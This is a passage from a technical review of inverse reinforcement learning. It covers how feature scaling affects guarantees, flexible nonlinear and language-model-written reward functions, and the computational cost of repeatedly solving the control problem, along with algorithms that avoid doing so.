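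The experiment had three conditions. The first used the features that had generated the reward. The second multiplied the list of features by a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1, so that each new feature was a mixture of all five and some weighted sum still gave the true reward. The third added noise to every feature, up to half the feature's largest value in either direction, so that no weighted sum could give the true reward. The table gives the mean error, with the deviation between runs in brackets.

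| Features | Max margin | Natural gradients | RPROP | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0011 (0.0068) |
| Linearly transformed | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0 (0) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0256 (0.0237) |
| Perturbed | 0.2473 (0.3007) | 0.0163 (0.0165) | 0.0197 (0.0179) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |

The error is the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits. If both policies are deterministic, the error is 2 in a state where their actions differ, so an average of 0.2473 means that they differ about 12 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for the original features.

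Neu and Szepesvári conclude that max margin performs much worse under the linear transformation. The table supports this only weakly, because the rise in error from 0.0473 to 0.0702 is small next to a deviation of 0.1476. The natural-gradient method should have about the same error with or without the transformation, but its error was 0.0051 in one row and 0 in the other, which gives an idea of the noise. The evidence that perturbed features hurt max margin is more convincing, since its error rose fivefold.

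The comparison also favoured the gradient methods, because they minimise the error that the table reports, whereas max margin is designed to match feature expectations. On a grid, an agent can often go north and then east or east and then north, and the return is the same. Choosing a different route from the expert's still counts as an error. A single wrong turn that leads to disaster, on the other hand, barely affects the score if the expert seldom visits that state. Neu and Szepesvári didn't report returns for the grids, so their results show that max margin copies actions less faithfully but not how much reward it loses.

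### Do the scales of the features matter?

Their main theoretical objection is that the 2004 guarantee holds only if the designer knows the correct scale of each feature. A simplified version of their argument uses two features, collisions and fast driving. The expert's feature expectations are (0, 5) and the learner's are (0.1, 5), so the distance between them is 0.1. With weights of −0.5 and 0.5, the expert earns 2.5 and the learner 2.45. If collisions mattered 100 times as much, with a weight of −50, the expert would still earn 2.5 but the learner would earn −2.5, even though the distance is the same.

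This is consistent with the theorem, because Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, and here they sum to 50.5. For larger weights, the guarantee limits the loss to ‖w‖ times the distance. That limit is 5 here, which is exactly what the learner loses. Rescaling a feature while keeping the reward the same always changes its weight by the inverse factor. *World Action Planner* (2026), a paper on decision-making for robots, gives a minimal example in which shrinking a feature by a factor η raises the weight it needs to 1/η.

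Dividing all the rewards by 50.5 satisfies the assumption but doesn't help the user much. The expert's return is then about 0.05, so a guarantee of coming within 0.1 of it still allows the learner a negative return. Neu and Szepesvári are therefore right that the guarantee can be worthless when the scales are badly chosen, but wrong if they mean that it fails.

In their second test problem, a boat sails across a small lake, and the true weights are −1, −2, −3, −4, −3 and, for heading straight into the wind, −100,000. If we divide these weights by their total so that they sum to 1, an error of 0.001 corresponds to about 100 in the original units, which is more than the difference between a good and a mediocre course across a 4 × 4 lake.

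The designer can fix this by scaling the features so that they all matter about equally, for instance by dividing the fast-driving feature by 100. But doing so requires knowing roughly how important each feature is, which is part of what IRL is meant to estimate.

### Building new features out of old ones

If the given features aren't enough, an algorithm can try to combine them. Ratliff and colleagues did this in 2007 with boosting, a technique that adds simple classifiers one at a time. According to *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010), the method first fits a linear reward and computes the best path under it. It then trains a small decision tree to distinguish the states on this path from those on the expert's. The tree's output becomes a new feature, and the method fits the weights again.

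Levine and colleagues proposed an alternative called FIRL. It finds a reward for each state such that the expert's actions are optimal and the rewards stay as close as possible to what the current features can express. It then fits a regression tree to these rewards. Each branch of the tree gives a combination of conditions, such as a high speed with a police car nearby, and these combinations become the features for the next round. Conditions that do not appear in the tree drop out.

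They compared the methods in a highway simulator with many irrelevant features. For a "lawful" driver they report the following:

| Method | Wrong actions (%) | Distance between feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9 | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosting, started with one relevant feature | 24.1 | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Boosting | 27.2 | 0.113 | 1.068 |
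| Maximum margin planning (linear) | 27.0 | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6 | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random weights or actions | 42.7 | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Boosting was no better than the linear method it extends. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant features, which boosting cannot discard. When they started it with a single speed feature that they knew to be relevant, the learned policy's average speed equalled the expert's to three decimal places. In the videos, however, the policy reaches that average partly by sometimes speeding in the right lane, which the lawful expert avoids.

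Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did little better than chance even on the distance between feature expectations, which is the quantity it tries to reduce. These tests come from the paper that introduced FIRL, and someone more invested in the older methods might have got better results from them, but the gap is large.

FIRL's selectivity has two drawbacks. It assumes that the demonstrated actions are optimal, which human driving usually isn't. Its rewards are also constant wherever the same conditions hold, so representing a reward that changes gradually or depends on a count requires a very large number of combinations of conditions.

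### Letting the reward take any shape

A Gaussian process can model rewards without explicitly combining features, by assuming that similar states have similar rewards. Levine, Koltun and Popović applied this idea in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). Their algorithm learns rewards at a limited number of reference points, often the feature values of states that the expert visited, and estimates other rewards by similarity to those points. It also learns how much each feature counts towards similarity, and the reward doesn't depend on a feature whose relevance falls to zero.

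A learner that estimates the rewards and the relevances together can improve the fit to the Gaussian process without limit by ignoring every feature and setting all rewards to zero, so Levine and colleagues had to add a prior that rules this out. With this prior, the algorithm learned from human demonstrations to drive fast but slow down near police cars, a combination that both FIRL and linear maximum-entropy IRL failed to capture accurately. It also lost less performance than those two methods as the number of irrelevant features grew.

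In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) object that this approach needs more computation as the number of reference points grows, and that a complicated reward needs many of them. They instead use a neural network, which takes the same computation to run however many demonstrations it was trained on. For each state, their method subtracts the number of visits the model predicts from the number the expert made. If the difference is positive, the reward there should rise, and backpropagation computes the weight changes that would raise it. With a single linear layer, the calculation reduces to the familiar difference in feature totals.

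They tested the network on two kinds of grid. In Objectworld, coloured objects are scattered over a 32 × 32 grid, and the features are the distances to the nearest object of each colour. A cell is good if it is near objects of two particular colours, bad if it is near only the first, and neutral otherwise. Linear maximum-entropy IRL did poorly there. The network matched the Gaussian process but needed more demonstrations to do so.

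In Binaryworld, every cell is red or blue, and the features are the nine colours in a cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. If the nonzero rewards are 1 and −1, even the best linear reward is wrong by 0.9 for some neighbourhood. A reward of zero everywhere is never wrong by more than 1, so the features barely help a linear method, although they fully determine the reward. The network learned this reward well. The Gaussian process needed many more demonstrations, because two neighbourhoods that differ in one cell look similar and can have opposite rewards. A later method based on FIRL also had difficulty, and Wulfmeier and colleagues calculate that it would need 512 combinations to describe the reward accurately.

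A network with wider filters can learn from the bare map, with no precomputed distances or neighbourhoods, but this took even more demonstrations. The network also overfitted slightly more than the Gaussian process when irrelevant colours were added to Objectworld. Wulfmeier and colleagues expect the need for extra data to matter little for robots that gather it themselves. That seems reasonable for a car that records ordinary traffic, but less so when a skilled person must demonstrate every task. The method also still has to solve the control problem after every change to the network.

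### A curved reward with fifteen parameters

Some nonlinear rewards need no more parameters than a linear one. Rusu and colleagues learn a single ideal point θ in the space of features, and a state's reward falls with the square of its distance d from that point. With ordinary distance, each feature contributes separately. They use hyperbolic distance, for which

d = arcosh( √(1+‖φ‖²) · √(1+‖θ‖²) − φ·θ )

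at the simplest setting of the curvature. The square root and the arcosh mix the features, so the effect of one depends on the values of the others.

On Objectworld with 50 objects, this reward led to better policies than a linear reward or a neural network. Rusu and colleagues also applied it to visitors walking round a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles, using the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's position as features. With 15 parameters, it predicted visitors' paths better than a network with 1,601. They had only 18 trajectories for training and four for testing, so the ranking could easily change with more visitors.

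A network can represent interactions between exhibits, but the one trained on 18 visitors learned almost none. The hyperbolic reward did contain some, but its formula practically guarantees interactions of some kind, so Rusu and colleagues checked them against the recordings. Pairs of exhibits with stronger interactions tended to be approached by the same visitors, and this remained true after they accounted for the distance between the exhibits.

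The formula is also a strong assumption. It fits people who like being at a particular combination of distances, but would fit Binaryworld poorly. The loss is no longer convex, and the user has to choose the curvature by trying several values.

### Asking a language model what matters

People usually know which features are relevant even when they can't say how to weight them, and language models have learned much of this. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to narrow down what a flexible reward may depend on. In the paper, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and the state has 19 components. Given a demonstration and an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", the language model marks the relevant components. Training then adds random noise to each of the others and penalises the reward network if its output changes.

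On average, a network given the instruction without this penalty needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. The marks don't have to be perfect. For clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant component, but about a fifth of the components it marked were irrelevant. For vague ones, such as "stay away", nearly half of the marked components were irrelevant, and it missed 9 percent of the relevant ones. Deleting the unmarked components worked poorly with these marks, whereas the penalty lets the network keep using an unmarked component if the demonstrations strongly support it.

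The simulated people's preferences in these tests were based on five features, such as the distance to the laptop, each with a weight of 1, −1 or 0. So the true reward was linear in features that a designer could have listed, but the network had to learn them from raw positions. The results show how to learn a flexible reward more efficiently, but they don't show that this task needed one.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the reward as a Python program. The model first receives states from expert trajectories and from random ones, and writes several candidate programs. Each program's score measures how well it separates the expert's states from the rest. The language model then revises the better programs using examples they got wrong, and the search keeps the programs with the highest scores. If necessary, the system trains a policy on the best program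 and adds the resulting trajectories to the non-expert examples, which exposes loopholes in the reward.

In BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks, eight expert trajectories per task were enough for the programs to separate expert states from others perfectly. On a task that requires opening two doors, policies trained on the learned reward always succeeded, while GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, succeeded 37 percent of the time with 2,000 trajectories. The comparison favors the programs because they received a symbolic description of the maze, while GAIL's reward model received images.

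A language model may also have seen public tasks like these in training, so Sapora and colleagues invented new ones and report success rates for two. On one, agents succeeded only 9 percent of the time, whether trained on the true reward or the learned one. On the other, which involved opening a matching door, agents succeeded 35 percent of the time with the learned reward and 79 percent with the true reward. The second result is what one would expect if familiarity had helped on the public tasks, but two tasks are too few to establish that it did.

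A person can read and correct such a program, which is an advantage over a network. But in the simulated robot tasks, the search took around 2,000 calls to the language model per task, and the programs did worse than GAIL with 200 trajectories on the most complex robot, a humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers, and think networks are better suited to inputs such as pixels.

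Rewards can also be designed without demonstrations. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) writes reward programs from a text description of the task and generates its own measures for grading them. The programs vary greatly in quality, so the system has to produce and compare many. This approach needs no expert, but it brings back the original difficulty of deciding how much each consideration should count.

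### What a flexible reward gives up

If the reward is nonlinear in the features, a learner can match the expert's total for every feature and still perform badly, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee no longer holds. When a neural network represents the reward, its last layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Matching the totals of those inputs would guarantee performance only if the expert's true reward were also a weighted sum of them, and nobody can check this from the demonstrations.

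A large network that takes both state and action as inputs can also learn the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities as its reward, which amounts to cloning the policy. Restricting the network to states, as AIRL does, or penalising complexity, as a Gaussian process does, makes this less likely. These restrictions limit the reward as the short list of features did before, but the limits are harder to see.

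A flexible reward function can work when there is enough data. Google Maps could fit its huge reward function because it had so many trips to learn from. With only a handful of demonstrations, a flexible learner may mistake a chance pattern for something the expert wants. Suppose 13 irrelevant yes-or-no properties each vary from one demonstration to the next like a coin toss. The probability that at least one of them is the same in every demonstration is 57 percent with five demonstrations and 2.5 percent with ten. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone carry a mug around a laptop and could conclude that the person likes curved paths.

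A linear reward does not prevent this if there are many features. On the highway with many irrelevant features, linear maximum margin planning failed in the same way as boosting, and the Gaussian process handled irrelevant features better than linear IRL did. The 2004 experiments avoided the problem because they used only a few features, all of them sensible. Hwang and colleagues also mention that a poor choice of hand-picked features can make a robot behave unsafely, because it optimises the wrong thing.

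### Linear rewards in 2026

The linear assumption remains common in new work, especially where authors want to prove results. Gammelli and colleagues still begin their textbook treatment of IRL algorithms with a true reward that is linear in features, and the transfer guarantees of Villin and colleagues require a known list of features and a known limit on the size of the weights.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features in large crowds, where each agent responds to the distribution of all the others. The features can depend on that distribution in any way, so the reward can include nonlinear effects such as congestion if someone has written a feature for them. Because the reward is linear in the features, the paper can prove that a policy that solves its feature-matching problem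 is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by switching to another policy.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use linear rewards to separate what individual experts like from what all of them must avoid. Their method sorts unlabelled trajectories into groups, learns a set of weights for each group, and looks for cells that every group seems to treat as forbidden. In a test on a 6 × 6 grid with 20 trajectories, it identified the water, but it also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither kind of expert had happened to go there. Each cell had one of four terrain types, and each type had its own feature. The experts' preferences were weights on these features, so the test could not show how the method would perform if the experts cared about something the features left out.

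## How much the repeated solving costs

A learner with accurate dynamics and good features still has to find the reward weights, and classical IRL solves the control problem again for every new guess at them. The total computation is the number of solves times the computation per solve. This is negligible on a small grid, but for a robot even one exact solve can be infeasible.

### Why each guess needs its own solution

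To judge a set of weights, the learner has to work out what behaviour they lead to and compare it with the recordings. In the walker example, raising the penalty for a fall from 19 to 21 points switches the best route from the cliff to the inland path, but raising it from 21 to 210 leaves the best route unchanged. The learner can find where the switch happens only by solving the control problem.

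Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write IRL as two nested problems. The outer problem is to minimise

−E[ Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where the average is over the expert's trajectories. This number is small when the policy π gives the expert's actions a high probability. The reward doesn't appear in the formula at all. It affects the result only through π, which is the solution of the inner problem: find the policy with the highest return under the current reward, plus a bonus for randomness. To improve the reward, the learner needs to know how the best policy would shift if the reward changed slightly, and for that it needs the best policy first.

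### From a grid to a robot

Abbeel and Ng solved their gridworld with value iteration, which estimates the best achievable return from every cell and improves these estimates in repeated sweeps. One sweep takes about 262,000 small calculations, because it covers 16,384 states, 4 actions in each state and 4 neighbouring cells where each action can end. Every sweep multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes about ln(1000)/(1−γ) ≈ 690 sweeps when γ = 0.99. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves the same rate of error reduction for the maximum-entropy version of value iteration.

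Each solve therefore takes roughly 180 million calculations. Computing the new policy's feature expectations adds about 45 million more, because that step follows one action per state instead of comparing four. The solves for the 30 passes in Abbeel and Ng's convergence chart required about 5 billion calculations, which a laptop now finishes in seconds. Even the 8.6 million solves that Theorem 1 allows would take less than three weeks on a single processor core doing a billion calculations per second.

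A neural network reward usually needs more solves than a linear one. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, note that all but a few IRL algorithms solve a reinforcement learning problem at every gradient step. At one solve per step, 10,000 gradient steps on the 2004 board would still take only about half an hour on one core.

The number of states is a much bigger problem. The board has two dimensions of 128 cells each, but a flying robot needs about twelve dimensions: three for position, three for orientation, and six for their rates of change. At the same resolution, that makes 128¹² ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ states. Storing one four-byte number for each would take nearly 80 trillion terabytes. A supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ calculations per second would need about ten years for a single sweep, even if each state still had only 4 actions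 and 4 neighbours. Rust's econometric method from the 1980s has the same problem; Kang calls it "computationally cursed" in the number of dimensions.

Some large problems have structure that makes the table unnecessary. If the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, as in the problem Kalman studied, a standard matrix equation gives the best controller even in dozens of dimensions. On a road map, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best route without hundreds of sweeps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) also cites optimised planners and controller design as cases where the inner loop is efficient. For other large problems, the learner usually has to use reinforcement learning from sampled experience. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster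 and colleagues, 2024) calls repeated use of such a solver a significant burden, since solving even one problem with continuous states and actions takes a lot of computation.

### When the solver has to explore

A solver that learns by trial and error has to find rewarding behaviour before it can improve on it. Swamy and colleagues prove that this search can take exponentially long. In the worst case, classical IRL needs on the order of |A|^T interactions with the environment, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps, before the gap between the learner's return and the expert's falls to half the maximum return. With 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 4²⁰, or about 10¹² interactions. A simulator running a million steps per second would take almost two weeks.

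The proof uses a tree. The agent starts at the root, each action leads down a different branch, and branches never rejoin, so every sequence of 20 actions ends at its own leaf. One leaf gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each candidate reward function puts the reward on a different leaf, and the solver can't tell which one until it gets there, so it has to try the leaves one by one. When the outer loop moves the reward to another leaf, the solver has to start the search again.

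The result also covers a variant of the loop in which the solver optimises the average of all reward guesses so far. Several leaves may then have a reward, but some rewards may be larger than others, so the solver still has to visit every leaf to find the best one.

Behavioural cloning solves the same task from one demonstration, by going left 20 times. Swamy and colleagues call the classical approach counter-intuitive because it turns the relatively easy problem of imitating an expert into repeatedly solving the harder problem of reinforcement learning. Their remedy, described in the next section, starts the learner in states that the expert visited.

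The lower bound assumes that the solver has no information about where the reward is. But the outer loop sets the reward function, so in principle the learner could look up which leaf has the reward. If it also had the tree's structure, it could trace the path back from that leaf to the root in 20 steps. The bound therefore applies to solvers that discover rewards only by collecting them, as most deep reinforcement learning methods do, not to the exact planner that Abbeel and Ng used.

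Most tasks are also much easier than the tree. Twenty moves on the 2004 board allow the same 10¹² action sequences, but they lead to at most 841 different cells, and what the agent learns about a cell is useful however it got there. Many tasks also give feedback along the way. In CartPole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of 500 pushes. Yet all three IRL methods that Sevriukov and colleagues compared learned a reward that could train a new policy to balance the pole for the full 500 steps. A long horizon alone evidently doesn't make a task exponentially hard. Large mazes with a reward only at the exit come closer to the worst case.

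### What researchers have measured

Trial and error can take a lot of computation even on a tiny problem. In *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) used a 5 × 5 grid on which every move succeeds. Value iteration needs at most about 70,000 calculations there, by the same count as before. DQN, a widely used deep reinforcement learning method, takes tens of thousands of steps in the environment to converge. Each of their training runs lasted 50,000 steps and made 50,000 updates to the network, with 1,024 examples per update, so the network processed about 51 million examples per run. An outer loop with 30 passes would bring the total to about 1.5 billion.

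*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) gives unusually clear figures for large models. Its method designs rewards instead of inferring them from an expert, but it has the same two loops as inverse reinforcement learning, and the inner loop uses most of the compute. Each outer step proposes eight rewards and trains a policy on each. The search takes 5 to 16 outer steps, or 40 to 128 training runs, plus one more run for the final policy. The eight runs in a step can happen in parallel on separate hardware, so elapsed time grows less than total compute.

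The computation needed for each solve also depends on the reward. Some proposed rewards led the policy to write longer outputs, which slowed training. For mathematics problems, the researchers therefore stopped each run at about 1.3 times the computation of ordinary training. Proposing four rewards per step instead of eight halved the computation needed for the search without reducing performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This suggests that some of the 40 to 128 runs were unnecessary, at least for that task.

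Sevriukov and colleagues trained each IRL method for 24 hours per task. One task was CartPole, whose state is only four numbers. The other was a linear-quadratic problem, which could be solved almost at once with the standard matrix equation if the dynamics were known. On this second task, their faster method retrained the policy before every reward update. In the same 24 hours, it made roughly a tenth as many reward updates as a method that improves the policy by only one step between updates, but did about as well. Each of its updates must therefore have taken about ten times as long, so the number of updates alone is a poor measure of computing time.

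The inner loop doesn't always take nearly all of the time. On CartPole, a faster way of calculating the reward update made each pass 1.29 times as fast, so the original calculation must have taken at least 22 percent of each pass, leaving at most 78 percent for training the policy and everything else.

### More than one control problem per guess

Learning from several environments multiplies the number of control problems to solve. A learner that has used ten environments and changes the weights 30 times during fitting has to solve 300 control problems. It then has to fit the weights again after the next demonstration.

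Villin and colleagues report that these solves account for most of their algorithm's computation. Choosing the next environment adds little, because the algorithm reuses policies it has already computed. The earlier method of Buening and colleagues needs many more solves to make this choice. At round k, the number is proportional to k times the number of available environments. With 100 mazes and 100 rounds, the total is about half a million solves, ignoring constant factors. A computer can solve one of these small mazes almost instantly. Villin and colleagues considered only problems that need no approximation and left larger ones to future work.

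Google Maps has a similar problem even though its dynamics never change, because each destination defines a slightly different control problem. The road network that Barnes and colleagues used has about 200 million states. One sweep over it for each of the 110 million training routes would require about 2 × 10¹⁶ state updates, and standard maximum-entropy IRL needs at least as many sweeps as there are steps across the network. The researchers avoided much of this work by splitting the world into regions and compressing the road graph. Training the global model still took so much computation that they first chose its settings on nine metropolitan areas.

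A faster planner can make the predictions worse. In those nine areas, Barnes and colleagues compared maximum-entropy IRL with a method that plans a single best route. With the same kind of reward model, maximum-entropy IRL predicted a driver's exact route on 50.1 percent of trips, and the single-route method did so on 46.8 percent. The single-route planner is so much faster that some users might reasonably accept this modest loss of accuracy.

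### When the solver stops short

On large problems, the solver rarely finds the best policy. If its policy differs from the expert's behaviour, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the solver caused the difference, and the learner usually changes the reward.

Suppose a driver picks the middle lane over the right lane 73 percent of the time, and the choice has no later consequences. In the maximum-entropy model, the middle lane's reward is then higher by 1, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Now suppose the solver always starts from an even split and stops halfway, so that it acts on only half of the difference. Given the correct reward, it chooses the middle lane 62 percent of the time. The learner therefore raises the middle lane's reward until the difference is 2. The half-trained policy now matches the driver, so comparing it with the recordings doesn't reveal the error. But if someone later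 solves the control problem fully with this reward, the car will pick the middle lane 88 percent of the time.

A solver that explores too little can do more damage. Suppose it never finds the walker's inland path, and the learner starts with a penalty of 10 points for a fall. The policy falls on 10 percent of its walks and the expert never does, so each update raises the penalty, say by 0.1. With an exact solver, the policy would switch to the inland path once the penalty passed 20, and the updates would stop. With this solver the updates continue indefinitely, and after 1,000 of them the penalty is 110, enough to justify a detour of 11 steps instead of two.

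Cooke and colleagues found that a solver can fail on a good reward. They ran maximum-entropy IRL on their 5 × 5 grid and obtained a reward with the same optimal policy as the original. DQN learned to reach the goal with the original reward but got stuck in another state with the inferred one. An IRL method with DQN as its inner loop could easily have rejected the inferred reward, even though it was correct. They didn't run such a loop, so it's unclear how often this happens in practice.

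Methods that calculate how the best policy responds to the reward are sensitive in another way. Sevriukov and colleagues' update assumes that the solver has reached the exact optimum and that the policy's form is flexible enough to represent it. The update also divides by a measure of how sharply the inner objective curves around the optimum. Where this curvature is close to zero, the division magnifies small errors, so the researchers add a constant to keep it stable. The final outer loss depended heavily on this constant. It averaged 185 with a constant of 1, 428 with 0.1 and 502 with 10, although the last two figures varied widely between runs.

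Abbeel and Ng wrote that extending their algorithm to approximate solvers "offers no special difficulties". This is largely right for the guarantee on the policy. The stopping test uses the policies the learner found, so a poor solver can't make a bad match to the expert look like a good one. But it can still waste passes or keep the loop from finishing.

The solver doesn't always have to find the best policy, either. Swamy and colleagues show that it is enough to do as well as the expert under each reward guess, provided that the outer loop chooses its guesses by a "no-regret" rule. Regret here measures how much more clearly the best single reward, chosen in hindsight, would have exposed the learner's shortcomings than the actual sequence of guesses did. Averaged over all the passes,

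expert's lead under the true reward ≤ expert's lead under the guesses + regret

If the learner matches the expert on every pass, the first term on the right is at most zero. A no-regret rule shrinks the second term towards zero as the passes continue, so the average of the learned policies ends up nearly as good as the expert under the true reward.

Early solves are easier if a policy only has to match the expert's score. In the lane example, the expert scores 32 under the first weights, (4, 2), while the best policy scores 40, so a solver could fall short of the best by 8 and still match the expert. This margin disappears when a guess makes the expert's behaviour optimal, as the true reward does if the expert is optimal. The solver then has to find an optimal policy to match the expert.

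## Algorithms that avoid solving the control problem in full

An algorithm can reduce the inner loop's computation by solving the control problem fewer times or by making each solve easier. Some methods estimate the reward without a control solver and need one only afterwards, to compute a policy. Almost all of them require something that the classical loop does not.

### Fewer solves: a game over the weights

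Syed and Schapire treat apprenticeship as a game between two players. One chooses a policy, and the other chooses reward weights that make this policy look as bad as possible beside the expert's. In their algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), all the weights start out equal, and every pass has the same steps:

1. Solve the control problem for the current weighted sum of features.
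2. Compute the new policy's total μᵢ for each feature i.
3. Multiply the weight of feature i by β raised to the power ((1−γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4, where μ_E,ᵢ is the expert's total and β is a number below 1.
4. Rescale the weights to sum to 1.

The more the policy outperforms the expert on a feature, the more the algorithm reduces that feature's weight, so the next solution of the control problem focuses on features where the learner does worse than the expert. The final policy is a mixture of all the policies found, each with equal probability.

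In the lane example, the expert has feature expectations (6, 4) and γ is 0.9. With equal weights, the two single-lane policies tie, so suppose the control routine returns the middle-lane policy. Its feature expectations are 4 above the expert's for the middle lane and 4 below for the right lane. The exponents are then 0.6 and 0.4, so the right lane gets the larger weight and the second solve returns the right-lane policy. The next three solves return middle, right and middle. After five solves, the mixture is 60 percent middle lane and 40 percent right lane, which matches the expert exactly. The projection version needed eleven solves to come within 1.

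The guarantee is much more conservative. For an error of 1 in this example, the formula gives about 2,800 passes, and the user has to fix the number in advance because β depends on it. Every pass still requires solving the control problem in full.

MWAL also assumes that more of every feature is better. A user who isn't sure about a feature can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for all 64 features of the 2004 gridworld raises the bound on the number of passes by only 17 percent, but the algorithm then merely mimics the expert, as Abbeel and Ng's does. If the user knows whether each feature is good or bad, MWAL can run without an expert, by setting the expert's totals to zero. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, this version drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road.

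### One linear program

Syed and colleagues removed the loop altogether. They searched over visit frequencies instead of reward weights, an idea that Abbeel and Ng had already suggested. Let x(s, a) be the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. These numbers have to satisfy one flow equation per state:

Σ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · P(s|s′, a′)

The left side sums the visits to s over all actions. The right side adds the probability of starting in s to the discounted visits that arrive from other states. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy all these equations are the visit counts of a policy that chooses each action with probability equal to its share of the visits to the state.

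Feature totals are sums of visits, so they are linear in x. The learner can therefore solve a single linear program that maximises B subject to the flow equations and, for each feature,

B ≤ (learner's total) − (expert's total)

The linear program finds the policy that maximizes its smallest margin over the expert across the features. For the 2004 gridworld, the program has 65,537 unknowns and 16,448 constraints. A linear program for planning with one known reward in the same gridworld has the same flow equations, so the program for learning from the expert is only slightly larger.

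Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took, on an ordinary desktop computer, to reach 95 percent of the expert's return. The times are in seconds:

| Board | Regions | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL, linear program in every pass | Single linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |
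| 128 × 128 | 64 | 406 | 308 | 4,953 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

The single program was the fastest on every board, and its lead was largest with many features. Much of that lead comes from how MWAL computed the feature totals. With 36 times as many regions, MWAL with value iteration took 38 times as long. The version that solves a linear program in every pass computes all the totals from one set of visit counts, and it took only 43 percent longer. The number of passes therefore can't have grown much, and most of the extra time with value iteration must have gone into evaluating the features one by one. An implementation that computed the visit counts once per policy would have come closer to the single program's speed.

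The single linear program does worse than MWAL when the expert is far from optimal. In a driving simulator, one expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions. Averaged over 10,000 randomly chosen sets of weights, the expert's return was 8.25, compared with 8.84 for the linear program's policy and 9.83 for MWAL's. No policy can beat this expert on speed, so B can't exceed zero. A policy that matches the expert's speed and is no worse on the other features achieves B = 0, and avoiding collisions as well would not raise B. Each time MWAL solves the control problem, it gives every feature a positive weight, so it improves on collisions too.

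The linear program still needs the complete transition table. It can't help with a robot that has too many states to list.

### Classification in place of control

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) introduces SCIRL, an algorithm that estimates the reward by training a classifier. Let μ_E(s, a) be the feature totals that would follow if the agent took action a in state s and behaved like the expert from then on. The classifier gives each action the score θ·μ_E(s, a) and picks the action with the highest score. Training adjusts θ until the classifier picks the expert's actions, and θ then serves as the reward weights.

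If the expert's action always scores highest, the weights satisfy the Ng and Russell condition in the recorded states.

For the walker, the inland path has seven steps and no falls, while the cliff path has five steps and 0.1 falls on average. If each step deducts 1 point, the classifier picks the inland path when a fall deducts more than 20 points. This is the same bound as before, but the learner didn't have to plan a route to find it.

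It did need the 0.1, though, which describes a path the walker never took. If the dynamics are known, computing μ_E for every state and action takes about as much work as evaluating one policy. With a simulator, the learner can instead run the expert's policy after each possible action. For a recording of 1,200 decisions with five possible actions at each, ten runs per action would come to 60,000 runs. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an extension called CSI, which uses regression to estimate unknown transition probabilities.

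If only the expert's recordings are available, Klein and colleagues suggest assuming that any other action delays the expert's by one step, so that its feature totals are γ times as large. They report that this worked on a driving simulator, although their theory doesn't cover it. It would fail badly in the walker example. The expert's action scores higher than the delayed copy if its total score is positive, so training raises the weights of whatever features appear in the recordings. The recordings contain steps but no falls, so the learned reward would treat every step as desirable and a fall as harmless. The shortcut is probably safest when the features describe things the expert seeks out.

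Klein and colleagues prove a bound on how far the expert can be from optimal under the learned reward:

C/(1−γ) · ( ε_Q + 2γ · R_max · ε_c/(1−γ) )

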